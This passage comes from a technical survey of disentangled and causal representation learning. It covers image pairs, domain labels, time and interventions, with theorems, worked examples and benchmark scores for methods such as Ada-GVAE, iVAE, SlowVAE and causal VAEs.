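| How the pairs differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Background colour |
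|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Renderer changes positions and colours | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The object's class never changes within a pair, so it should always be part of the content. But with colour distortion or large crops alone, the encoder captured the class only partly, apparently because it relied on easier cues that the two versions shared. It recovered the class reliably only when crops and colour distortion were combined, as in practical image recognition.

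Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that the combination isolates class as the only content variable. But the code also predicted the spotlight's position with a score of 0.93, which contradicts this conclusion because the position is independent of class. This may be partly because the encoder had more outputs than there were content variables. In the artificial data, such an encoder used the extra outputs for style because doing so raises the entropy. *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations* (2023) addresses this problem with a method designed to recover only content at different code sizes.

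### More views, or assumptions instead of pairs

Additional views can divide the content block into smaller parts. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) considers views that each depend on only some of the latent variables, as an X-ray and a blood test each show part of a patient's health. Contrastive learning on any set of views identifies the block of variables that those views share. Intersections of identified blocks are also identifiable, but removing one block from another requires the part removed to be independent of the part that remains.

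One example has six latent variables and four views. View 1 lacks variable 6, view 2 lacks variable 4, view 3 lacks variable 5 and view 4 lacks variable 3. All four views share variables 1 and 2, and the first three also share variable 3. Variable 3 is therefore identifiable on its own if it is independent of variables 1 and 2. Variables 1 and 2 appear in every view, so no combination of views can separate them.

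*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) extends identification to the style block without assuming that style and content are independent. The result requires data from several domains whose styles differ sufficiently, and a condition on the generator's Jacobian.

*Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses no supervision. Suppose that one region of an image responds to the lamp and the wall colour, and another to the lamp and the floor colour. The paper proves that the variables both regions share, here the lamp, cannot mix with those that affect only one region. This guarantee requires that the fitted model link variables to pixels no more densely than the true process does, and that the variables' effects vary enough between images. But a pixel counts as responding to a factor if it does so in any image, so when objects move around the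 scene, most pixels may count as responding to most factors, and comparing regions then separates few of them.

A penalty on the number of links raised FactorVAE's average DCI score on Shapes3D from 0.48 to 0.58 over three seeds and reduced its standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.03. On Cars3D, the score barely changed, from 0.135 to 0.144. The same penalty raised the score of EncDiff, a diffusion-based method, from 0.90 to 0.95 on Shapes3D but slightly lowered it on MPI3D, from 0.68 to 0.67.

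## Pairs of images that differ in a few unknown factors

The guarantees for match pairs require a record of which factors each pair shares, and many pairs come without one. For example, two photographs of a robot arm taken a moment apart may differ only in one joint angle and the background. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that such pairs can determine the factors if the learner knows how many of them change, even if it doesn't know which ones. They also built an algorithm that estimates this number from the images.

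### What the theorem requires

Suppose a photograph x₁ has d factors with values z. To make its partner x₂, choose at random a set S of d − k factors to keep, and redraw the other k from their original distributions:

$$x_1 = g^*(z),\qquad x_2 = g^*(z'),\qquad z'_i = z_i \text{ if } i\in S,\quad z'_i \text{ redrawn if } i\notin S$$

Here g* is the process that forms the images. The learner sees x₁ and x₂ but neither z nor S. The theorem has four conditions:

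- The factors are independent and have continuous distributions.
- The process g* is smooth and invertible, and its inverse is smooth, so an image determines all its factors.
- Every pair has the same number of changes, k, and the learner knows it.
- The choice of S varies enough. For every factor, two independent draws of S must have a positive probability of having that factor, and no other, in common.

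Under these conditions, every model that satisfies the same constraints and exactly reproduces the distribution of pairs is disentangled, meaning that each of its coordinates is an invertible function of one factor.

The 45-degree rotation of pose and light shows why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem. The rotated model produces the same single photographs as the true one. In the real pairs, however, either the pose or the light changes, but never both. When only the head turns, both rotated coordinates change. If the rotated model makes its own pairs by keeping one coordinate and redrawing the other, pose and light always change together, so enough data will distinguish its pairs from the real ones.

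With three factors, some pairs share pose and light, and others share pose and identity. A coordinate that stays equal in both kinds of pair depends on pose alone, by the same reasoning as in the intersection rule of Shu and colleagues. Here the learner isn't told which kind each pair is, so its only possible error is to keep the same two coordinates unchanged in both kinds. A smooth, invertible code rules this out, because those two coordinates would depend on pose alone and the remaining one would have to encode both identity and light.

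The condition on S requires that two sets of d − k factors can have exactly one factor in common. Any two such sets have at least d − 2k in common, so k must be at least (d − 1)/2, which is 2 for the five factors of dSprites. As stated, the theorem excludes pairs with a single change on every standard image set except Cars3D, which has three factors. The conclusion still holds for such pairs if every factor is sometimes the one that changes. When only the pose changes, all coordinates but one stay fixed, so only one coordinate can depend on pose. The same reasoning applies to every other factor.

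### Guessing which coordinates changed

The algorithm is a β-VAE with an extra step between the encoder and the decoder. For each pair of images, it proceeds as follows:

1. Encode both images. For each coordinate i, compute the KL divergence δᵢ between the two distributions that the encoder outputs.
2. Set a threshold halfway between the largest and smallest divergence, τ = ½(max δᵢ + min δᵢ).
3. Treat every coordinate with δᵢ below τ as shared, and replace its two distributions with an average.
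4. Decode both codes, and train on the usual objective for the two images.

The method is called Ada-GVAE ("Ada" for adaptive) when it uses the average from Hosoya's Group VAE, and Ada-ML-VAE when it uses the weighted average from the ML-VAE.

Suppose the code has five coordinates and the divergences are 0.02, 0.05, 3.1, 0.04 and 1.9. The threshold is (3.1 + 0.02)/2 = 1.56, so the algorithm averages the first, second and fourth coordinates and leaves the third and fifth free. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.2, a divergence of 3.1 corresponds to means 0.5 apart and one of 0.02 to means 0.04 apart. The decoder can then reconstruct the differences between the two images only from the free coordinates, as with the clamping of Kulkarni and colleagues.

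The threshold can find the wrong number of changes even if the encoder is already disentangled, although Locatello and colleagues state that it always finds the right number. If the fifth divergence were 1.2 instead of 1.9, because the camera had moved by one small step while the arm swung right across the picture, the threshold would still be 1.56. The algorithm would then average away a real change. Unless all the divergences are equal, the rule also leaves at least one coordinate free and averages at least one, so it cannot handle a pair in which everything changed.

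The theorem assumes exact distribution matching, unlimited data and a known, constant k, whereas the algorithm optimizes an approximate objective on finite data and estimates k separately for each pair. The algorithm also uses the encoder's divergences to determine what the encoder should learn next, even early in training, when the encoder has learned almost nothing. Early errors might therefore reinforce themselves. The theorem does not address this possibility, so it has to be tested experimentally.

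### Six thousand models with pairs, nine thousand without

Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 weakly supervised models on dSprites, SmallNORB, Cars3D, Shapes3D and the version of MPI3D that uses photographs of a real robot. They compared the two adaptive methods with the original Group VAE and ML-VAE, using six regularisation strengths, ten random seeds and several values of k. The baseline was 9,000 unsupervised models, trained with the same six methods that had given erratic results in the study of 12,600 models. The project took about 5.85 years of computing time on one graphics processor.

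The table gives median scores for Ada-GVAE when the number of changed factors varied at random from pair to pair. For each image set and score, the unsupervised column shows the highest median among the six methods, and picking that method requires labels.

| Image set | DCI, best unsupervised method | DCI, Ada-GVAE | MIG, best unsupervised method | MIG, Ada-GVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
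| SmallNORB | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Cars3D | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3D | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| MPI3D | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The advantage is large on Shapes3D and dSprites. It almost disappears on SmallNORB, and on MPI3D it depends on which score is used. SmallNORB and MPI3D are the two sets of photographs, and their small or detailed objects are hard for a VAE to reconstruct. GANs that Shu and colleagues trained on annotated pairs did especially well on both, although the experimental conditions differed too much for a close comparison.

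Most of the best models had β = 1, the plain ELBO, whereas unsupervised methods usually need a much heavier KL penalty. This suggests that training on pairs encourages disentanglement, as the penalty was supposed to.

Scores were highest on all five image sets when only one factor changed between the paired images (k = 1), and they fell steadily as k grew. When all but one factor changed, the models scored close to an ordinary β-VAE. Pairs of nearly identical photographs are therefore more useful for training than pairs that have little in common.

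### Selection by reconstruction loss

In the unsupervised study, no metric computed without labels correlated with disentanglement, so a user could not identify the good runs. Training on pairs largely removes this difficulty. Locatello and colleagues ranked the weakly supervised models by reconstruction error, measured after the averaging step, and found that models with lower error tended to have higher disentanglement scores. Ranking by the ELBO or the total training loss worked about as well.

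The averaging step explains the difference. An ordinary VAE can reconstruct perfectly from a rotated code. But if the code mixes pose with light, the averaging destroys information the decoder needs, which raises the reconstruction error. Ada-GVAE models chosen this way were competitive with unsupervised models chosen using labels for every factor.

### A record of one change when several happened

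When exactly one factor changed and the algorithm received its identity, the original Group VAE and ML-VAE generally scored higher on MPI3D than the adaptive versions. Locatello and colleagues then changed a random number of factors but identified only one of them to the original methods. The original methods' scores dropped below those of the adaptive versions, which received no information about which factors changed. The drop was largest on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, which have the most factors.

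The cause is probably the averaging. If the record mentions only the lamp but the wall colour also changed, the method gives both images the same wall-colour code. The decoder cannot draw two different walls from one value, so training pushes wall colour into the lamp's coordinate, the only one that still differs. An engineer who logs the intended change in every pair but misses others, such as a passing cloud, would do better to discard the log. The 2020 paper only suggests combining the two approaches by using the record for the named factor and guessing the others.

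### Shifted data, fairness and visual puzzles

The next experiments tested whether the codes are useful by training more than a million small classifiers on them. Several tests imitate problems people have with ordinary classifiers.

To test performance on shifted data, Locatello and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a factor such as object shape from 10,000 examples in which every object was red, then tested it on objects of all the other colours. Accuracy was lower than on an ordinary test set, but the two ranges of accuracy overlapped considerably, and both were far above guessing from class frequencies. Models with higher disentanglement scores or lower reconstruction loss performed better under the shift. The encoder had already been trained on pairs that included objects of every colour, so the shift was new only to the classifier. Cars3D and SmallNORB were too small for this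 test, since fixing their finest factor leaves 96 and 270 images.

The fairness test measured how much a classifier's predictions for one factor varied with another factor that should not matter. Low reconstruction loss again correlated with fairer predictions, as strongly as the disentanglement scores did. With k = 1, the adaptive method also led to fairer classifiers than unsupervised models selected with some labels. But the "sensitive" factors were properties such as wall colour, which were independent of all the other factors by construction. In data about people, sensitive attributes are usually correlated with what a classifier predicts, and most unfairness comes from that correlation.

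The last task used puzzles modelled on Raven's matrices, with panels from Shapes3D, in which the solver picks the missing panel of a 3 × 3 grid from six candidates. Networks given better codes learned the task from fewer examples, but the advantage vanished once examples were plentiful. All of these results are mainly correlations, across trained models, between the quality of the codes and performance on data of this kind.

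### The same push applied to every scene

Locatello and colleagues' theorem requires independent factors. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations*, drop this condition but assume more about the changes. Each change adds a fixed, unknown amount to a factor instead of redrawing it, as when a key press always moves a game character by the same distance. The factors can depend on each other in any way, as long as their joint distribution is continuous and covers the whole space. The learner has to know which pairs underwent the same change, but not what the change did. In the game, this means knowing which key was pressed, but not how it moves the character.

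The encoder f must satisfy f(x̃ₖ) = f(x) + δ′ₖ, where x̃ₖ is the scene after push k and δ′ₖ is the learner's guess at its effect. Let a(z) be the code that the encoder gives to a scene with factors z. If the true push is δₖ, the requirement becomes

$$a(z+\delta_k) = a(z) + \delta'_k \quad\text{for every } z$$

Each push thus changes the code by the same amount wherever the scene starts. If there are as many independent pushes as factors, and the map a satisfies some smoothness conditions, then a must be a linear map plus a constant, a(z) = Az + c, and so Aδₖ = δ′ₖ. If each real push also changes only one factor, and the learner restricts each guessed push to one coordinate, then A sends each factor's axis to a coordinate axis, so it can only reorder and rescale the factors. This rules out a rotated code, in which a push on the pose alone would change two coordinates.

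A push may also change several factors at once, such as a ball's horizontal and vertical coordinates. If there are two balls and each push changes both coordinates of one ball, the learner can separate the balls from each other but not the two coordinates of the same ball. Adding pushes that move both balls sideways, and others that move both up or down, separates all four coordinates, because each coordinate is then the only one that two kinds of push both change.

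Ahuja and colleagues tested this on rendered pictures of two, three and four balls, and scored the results by the mean correlation between each true position and its matching coordinate.

| Number of balls | One position per push | Two positions per push, few combinations | Two positions per push, every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

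On artificial data with 20 uniformly distributed factors, the score was 0.99 when every example received all 20 pushes, but 0.82 when each received only one. The method also requires knowing the number of factors in advance. Outside a game or a laboratory, the hardest assumption to meet is that the same push acts in the same way on every scene, or at least on all similar ones.

### Swapping instead of averaging

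If two images share a factor, swapping their coordinates for it should not change the decoded images. *SW-VAE* (Zhu, Xie and Abd-Almageed, 2022) bases its training on this idea. It generates pairs that differ in at most k factors, keeps the k coordinates with the largest KL divergence in place, swaps the rest between the two codes and decodes again. The loss penalises any difference between the images before and after the swap. Training starts with one swapped coordinate and gradually increases both that number and the number of factors that differ.

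SW-VAE had a MIG of 0.42 on dSprites, compared with 0.27 for Ada-GVAE. SW-VAE needs the maximum number of changed factors as an input, while Ada-GVAE's algorithm estimates the number for each pair, so part of SW-VAE's lead may come from extra information. Its gradual schedule may also account for some of the lead. Zhu and colleagues describe SW-VAE as the more weakly supervised method because Ada-GVAE requires the exact number of changed factors, but only Ada-GVAE's theorem requires it.

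*Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) instead swaps the part that differs. It takes two objects that differ in exactly one factor and replaces the first object's value for that factor with the second's. The decoder must then produce the second object. This tests more directly whether one component controls one property, but it requires pairs with a single difference.

*Modular Representations for Weak Disentanglement* (Valenti and Bacciu, 2022) returned to labels and named changes, such as "move left" or "change shape". The model represents each factor with a separate block of eight variables, and the distribution of each block comes from labelled examples of that factor's values. An earlier version needed labelled examples of combinations of values. The number of combinations multiplies with each added factor and reaches 12,000 in the hardest version of the Shapes3D task.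 With separate blocks, the same 1,000 labelled images serve every factor. The model carried out 63% of the named changes correctly, against 12% for the earlier version with 12,000 labels. The reported DCI and MIG scores are less informative because Valenti and Bacciu converted each block into a predicted factor value before scoring it.

### From resampled pairs to photographs

The obvious objection to the 15,000-model study is that its image pairs were constructed artificially. Locatello and colleagues drew a value for every factor, redrew some of the values, and looked up the two matching images. The algorithm never saw the values, but constructing the pairs required knowing all of them. Even the photographs in MPI3D cover every combination of factor settings, so they could be paired as exactly as rendered images.

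Naturally occurring pairs would differ from pairs made by redrawing factors in at least two ways. First, a redrawn joint angle can take any value, while a real joint usually moves a few degrees between one photograph and the next, which makes divergences small and the halfway threshold less reliable. Second, some factors change in every pair. Locatello and colleagues treat camera noise as a set of additional factors, but noise differs between any two photographs, so these factors are never shared and the condition on S fails for them.

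One way around the problem is to learn from synthetic pairs and then move to photographs. In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) trained Ada-GVAE on synthetic pairs that differed in one factor and applied the encoder to real images without further supervision. Earlier robot experiments, included in Dittadi's *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2022), had transferred codes from simulation to reality, but their simulated images copied the real scene in detail. Dapueto and colleagues used synthetic images that were quite different from the real ones. With an encoder trained on the coloured version of dSprites, a classifier identified which of 51 categories a photographed household object belonged to 86% of the time. When the classifier used only the single most relevant coordinate, its accuracy was only 37%. The DCI score was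 0.08 and the MIG 0.02.

The code kept information about the objects but hardly separated the factors. Viewing angle, which cannot be learned from flat shapes, was predicted no better than chance. Dapueto and colleagues conclude that further training on the target images never does harm, but in this case it reduced the DCI score to about 0.06. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) uses the same transfer approach because there are no benchmark sets of real microscope images with annotated factors. The lack of annotations also makes it hard to check whether the transfer has worked.

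*Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (Zhang, Ghaemi et al., 2026) uses real pairs, each made of two different CelebA photographs of the same celebrity. Its method, AdaSSL, has no decoder. It predicts the code of one photograph from the code of the other plus a small extra code r. A network infers r from both, and r should describe what changed. A penalty on the information in r prevents it from copying the code being predicted.

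They first compared it with Ada-GVAE on rendered images of teapots that varied in ten factors, again using simulated pairs. They measured how well a linear predictor recovered the factors (R², where 1 is perfect).

| Method | DCI | R² |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE, no pairs (β = 100) | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Ada-GVAE (β = 100) | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| AdaSSL, simplest version | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| AdaSSL, linear version | 0.28 | 0.93 |

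Pairs helped Ada-GVAE separate the factors but not capture them. AdaSSL captured much more, though how well it separated them depended heavily on how r entered the prediction.

On the celebrity photographs, a linear classifier predicted 40 attributes of people absent from training, scored by F1. When training altered the images only slightly, ordinary contrastive learning on two versions of one photograph scored 0.27. Using pairs of different photographs of the same person raised this to 0.55, and AdaSSL reached 0.58. With strong cropping and colour changes, the three scores were 0.60, 0.58 and 0.60. Real pairs therefore gave most of the benefit of strong artificial alterations, but combining the two gave almost no further gain. When Zhang and colleagues supplied the true attribute differences in place of r, the score was 0.68, so knowing what changed helped more than the pairs alone. The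 other runs needed no annotation of the changes, though pairing different photographs required knowing that they showed the same person. The experiment did not include Ada-GVAE, and it measured prediction, not disentanglement.

A physical experiment with known factors avoids that last limitation. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a light tunnel with a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters, a camera and several sensors. The five true factors are the lamp's red, green and blue levels and the filters' angles. An ordinary supervised network could predict all five from the images, so the images contain enough information to recover them.

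Gamella and colleagues tested the multi-view method of Yao and colleagues, which extracts what two kinds of measurement share. It failed to separate the two filter angles, even though one set of sensor readings tracked one of the angles almost perfectly. Another method, which learns from interventions on one factor at a time, reached a mean correlation of 0.89 with the true factors on simulated images of the tunnel but only 0.29 on the real ones. The two sets differed mainly in noise. Gamella and colleagues did not test Ada-GVAE, but the theorem for pairs also assumes a noise-free, invertible process.

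Larger and more complex images usually require methods without theoretical guarantees. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports strong results for both attributes and objects, but states that its method has no guarantees and that methods with guarantees work only on simple data. It also assumes that the user knows the target factors in advance, knowledge that unannotated pairs were meant to make unnecessary.

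## Domain labels, time and interventions as supervision

Many image collections contain no pairs of nearly identical pictures but include a record of how the images were gathered. A scan is labeled with the name of a hospital, a video frame has a place in a sequence, and a laboratory image belongs to an experiment with known settings. These records do not give the values of the factors, but they can still help because the distribution of the factors often differs between hospitals, times or experiments while the process that turns factors into images stays the same.

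### A separate prior for each context

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built the identifiable VAE (iVAE) for data of this kind. The learner observes a side variable u along with each image x. This can be a class label, a time index or the name of a hospital. The model replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on u:

$$p(z|u) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i|u)$$

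The factors must be independent among examples with the same u, but can be correlated in the pooled data. The encoder also receives u, and training maximises a lower bound on log p(x|u).

The pose and lighting of a face show why domain labels help. If they are independent standard normal variables, a model that rotates them by 45 degrees fits just as well. Now suppose the photographs come from two studios. In studio A both variables have variance 1, but in studio B people turn their heads more and pose has variance 4. The rotated variables then have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 in studio B. The iVAE's prior requires the latent variables to be independent within each studio, so the rotated model no longer fits.

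If the studios differ only in average pose, the rotated variables stay independent in both, so the rotated model fits again. Khemakhem and colleagues prove more generally that when the variables are normal and only their means change, the data determine them only up to a linear mixture.

### Eleven contexts for five factors

Two studios rule out this rotation, but the theorem must also rule out every nonlinear mixture. Let n be the number of latent variables and k the number of statistics per variable whose weights change with u. A normal variable whose mean μ and variance σ² both change with u has k = 2, because its log-density is a weighted sum of z and z², with weights μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), plus a constant.

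The theorem requires nk + 1 sufficiently different values of u. Five such variables have 5 × 2 = 10 changing weights, so they need 11 contexts. The count follows from a subtraction. Leaving out noise, the log-density of an image in context u is the log-density of its code plus a term for how the decoder stretches space. That term is the same in every context, so it cancels when one context is subtracted from another:

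$$\log p(x|u_l) - \log p(x|u_0) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big[\lambda_{ij}(u_l)-\lambda_{ij}(u_0)\big]\,T_{ij}(z_i) + \text{constant}$$

T stands for the statistics (z and z²) and λ for their weights. The left side depends only on the data, so every model that fits the data must give it the same value. Each context beyond the first gives one linear equation in the ten unknown statistics, and ten independent equations determine them up to a linear map. If k is at least 2 and the decoder is smooth, one can also prove that each learned coordinate depends on a single factor. If only the variances change, then k = 1 and six contexts are enough.

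The ten weights must also vary independently across contexts, so eleven hospitals whose patients differ only in age would not be enough. Using the ten digit classes of MNIST as u would give one context too few for five variables, so it would cover at most four. The other assumption is that the variables are independent given u, and adding contexts does not help if it is false. For example, age and severity are not independent given u if older patients have more severe disease within every hospital.

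Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on five artificial signals, divided into 40 time segments of 1,000 points each and mixed by a neural network. The segment number served as u. They generated the data to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The iVAE's mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between the true factors and their matching latent variables was above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all failed to recover the signals. After publication, they found an error in their proof for discrete observations and withdrew that part of the claim, although their simulations suggest that a similar result holds.

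### Small steps and occasional jumps

Recordings over time provide a side variable without extra labeling. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) lists two choices from earlier work by Hyvärinen and Morioka, the label of a time segment and the previous time point. Their method for the first, time-contrastive learning, trains a classifier to predict which segment an observation came from. Khemakhem and colleagues found that when one observed signal was enough to identify the segment, the classifier became accurate without unmixing the signals.

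Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, asked what real motion looks like. They measured how the position and size of objects changed between video frames, using more than 300,000 transitions from YouTube clips and a self-driving car dataset called KITTI. Most changes were tiny and a few were large. Their model, the SlowVAE, gives the first frame's code a standard normal prior and the next frame's code the prior

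$$p(z_t|z_{t-1}) \propto \prod_i \exp\big(-\lambda\,|z_{t,i}-z_{t-1,i}|^{\alpha}\big)$$

The changes are normally distributed when α = 2, and smaller values of α make them sparser. An α of about 0.5 fitted the video data best, but Klindt and colleagues used α = 1, the Laplace distribution, because it gives a simple formula for the loss.

Suppose a head turns by one unit while the lamp stays still. With λ = 6 and α = 1, the penalty in the exponent is 6. In the rotated code both variables change by 0.71, so the penalty is 6 × 1.41 = 8.5. With α = 2 the penalty would be 6 in both codes, because rotation does not change squared distances. The theorem therefore requires α below 2. Under this condition, a model that matches the distribution of frame pairs exactly, with the correct α and λ, recovers the factors up to their order and sign. The method needs only pairs of adjacent frames, not the number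 of factors that changed between them.

Klindt and colleagues chose the model's settings using a score that needs no labels and kept them fixed across 13 datasets. The table gives the mean MCC over ten seeds. The comparison includes Ada-GVAE and permutation-contrastive learning (PCL), a method by Hyvärinen and Morioka based on the previous time point.

| Image pairs | PCL | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
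| dSprites, new values drawn uniformly | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| dSprites, Laplace changes | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Natural Sprites, discrete values | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Natural Sprites, continuous values | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| KITTI pedestrians, 0.05 seconds apart | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| KITTI pedestrians, 0.15 seconds apart | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Natural Sprites are simple shapes that move and change size as objects in YouTube videos did. The SlowVAE had no real advantage on them, with a DCI score of 0.19 on the discrete version against 0.22 for Ada-GVAE. Shape and orientation never change within a pair of frames, so the pairs don't directly help separate the two. The KITTI images are outlines of real pedestrians with three factors: horizontal position, vertical position and size. The SlowVAE did clearly better on these when the frames were further apart in time, perhaps because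 frames 0.05 seconds apart barely differ.

In the first row, the SlowVAE performed best even though the changes contradicted its prior. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge several other ways its assumptions can fail in practice. An object that approaches the camera changes position and size together, and when one object hides another, the image-forming process can't be inverted.

### Pairs before and after an intervention

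When one factor causes another, the two are not independent given the context or the previous frame. For example, if a robot arm presses a button that lights a lamp, the arm's position and the lamp's brightness are statistically dependent. Causal representation learning tries to recover both the factors and the graph of which causes which. It models each factor as a function of its direct causes and its own noise variable. A perfect intervention replaces that function with a new random value that doesn't depend on the causes.

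In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) extended the theorem for pairs with independent factors to arbitrary causal graphs. The learner sees a system before and after a random intervention on at most one variable, but doesn't know which one. In a hypothetical system, the arm position could be z₁ = ε₁ and the brightness z₂ = z₁ + ε₂, so the arm position affects the brightness.

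| | Arm z₁ | Brightness z₂ | Noise ε₁ | Noise ε₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After moving the arm to 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| After setting the brightness to 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Moving the arm changes both causal variables but only one noise value. (In the last row, 3 is the noise that would have produced a brightness of 4 without the intervention.) A method that looks for the coordinate that changed would therefore find the noise variables, with brightness minus arm position as its second coordinate. The perfect intervention shows which code is causal, because the new brightness is independent of the arm, while the new value of ε₂ depends on it.

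By the theorem, a model that matches the distribution of pairs recovers the variables and the graph, up to relabelling and a rescaling of each variable. The variables must be real-valued, the decoder must be smooth and invertible, and each variable must sometimes be the only one intervened on.

Brehmer and colleagues first tried a VAE that searches over graphs explicitly, but training often got stuck on a wrong graph. Their second version encodes each image as a set of noise values, estimates which value changed between the two images in a pair, and sets the others equal, much as Ada-GVAE does. Another network converts the noise values into causal variables. They compared this version with a β-VAE and with a VAE that trains on the same pairs but assumes independent factors. The table gives DCI disentanglement scores.

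| Data | Causal model | Pairs, independent factors assumed | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial variables | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Rendered objects under a spotlight, three variables | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Simulated robot arm and lights | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

On the robot images, the model that assumed independence identified the intervened variable every time but scored 0.34. One would expect this if it had learned the noise variables.

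These are some of the highest scores on images for any method with a guarantee, but the images are simulated and have few factors. The model worked reliably with up to about ten variables in artificial data and had trouble when the lights could only be on or off. Real recordings also rarely show the same system with all other noise unchanged.

### How many interventions each variable needs

Biologists often cannot measure the same cell before and after a treatment, so they have separate datasets for treated and untreated cells. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, studied this setting when all causal relations and the mixing are linear. They showed that one perfect intervention per latent variable, plus one dataset without interventions, is sufficient to recover the model and, in the worst case, necessary.

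Their example has a cause Z₂, an effect Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁, and two measurements, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂. With noise of variance 1, the measurements have variances 20 and 13 and covariance −16. An intervention that cuts the cause's variance to ¼ changes these to 8, 6.25 and −7. A second model with two unrelated variables, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂, gives the same values before and after the intervention, so these data cannot determine whether Z₂ affects Z₁. A perfect intervention on the effect, with a new variance of 1, distinguishes the models. The true model then gives 8, 5 and −6, which the second model cannot produce by changing the variance of either variable.

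Soft interventions change a variable's dependence on its causes without removing it. One soft intervention per variable still reveals which variables influence which, but not whether the influence is direct. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) proves that one perfect intervention per variable also suffices for non-Gaussian data with more latent variables than measurements, a case where covariances alone are not enough.

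Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, dropped the linearity assumption. For two variables, one perfect intervention on each and a dataset without interventions suffice for identifiability, unless the mechanisms are finely tuned to one another. For any number of variables, their theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each. The learner must know which two datasets share a target, but need not know what the target is. The table compares the theorems' requirements for five variables.

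| Theorem | Relations between the variables | Mixing | Data for five variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues, mean and variance change | Independent within each context | Any injective function plus noise | 11 contexts |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Any causal graph | Smooth and invertible | One collection of before-and-after pairs covering all five interventions |
| Squires and colleagues | Linear causal graph | Linear | 5 interventions and 1 dataset without |
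| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any causal graph | Smooth and invertible | 10 interventions, in 5 known pairs |

Fewer interventions may be enough in practice. In a small experiment with three artificial variables and one intervention on each, von Kügelgen and colleagues still recovered the variables approximately when the causal order was known.

### When the assumed structure is wrong

All these theorems assume that the data came from a model of the stated form. Nelson and colleagues note that the iVAE result strictly concerns statistical identifiability, and that it extends to the true factors only if the real process has the same form as the model. Poor fit can sometimes reveal a wrong model. Von Kügelgen and colleagues trained models on data from 50 artificial processes with two variables, giving some models the correct graph and intervention targets and others wrong ones. The correct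 model usually assigned the highest probability to new data, and only it recovered the variables, with an MCC near 1.

Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, show that a model can also fit the data well and still recover the wrong factors. Some identifiability theorems assume a piecewise linear decoder. Such functions can approximate any continuous function, including the decoders of wrong solutions, so a tiny violation of the assumption can make the theorem useless. In their example, a piecewise linear decoder twists two normal variables by an angle that depends on their distance from the centre. The theorem covers this decoder, but the twisted data look almost exactly like untwisted data. A VAE that started from the true solution moved away from it during training, to a simple rotation. Buchholz and Schölkopf also prove that small violations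 cause only small errors if the decoder nearly preserves distances and the factors are independent and non-Gaussian.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*, weaken a different assumption, that separate regions of an image are independent once the latent variables are known. In a chest X-ray, for example, how deeply the patient breathed in can depend on the disease and affects many regions at once. Li and colleagues prove that if the violation is small enough, the code is still an invertible function of the true variables. For larger violations, they show that the error is at most proportional to the size of the violation. Separating the individual variables requires exact invertibility, and also that the variables are independent and sparsely linked to the image. The bound depends on the true latent variables, so a user cannot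 compute it from images alone.

Methods that learn from interventions have done poorly in tests on real images. Gamella and colleagues tested CITRIS on images from their light tunnel, where a multi-view method had already failed. CITRIS learns from sequences with a record of which factor someone intervened on at each step. The latent variables assigned to a factor predicted it with an average R² of only 0.09 on real images and 0.12 on simulated ones. Because CITRIS failed on both, the real camera's noise cannot be the main cause, but Gamella and colleagues could not rule out training problems. The method that learns from single-factor interventions, which had recovered the factors from simulated images but not from real ones, also learned a less accurate causal graph from real images. That graph differed from the true one by 7.6 edges on average, compared with 2.0 in simulation, and varied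 widely between the five runs.

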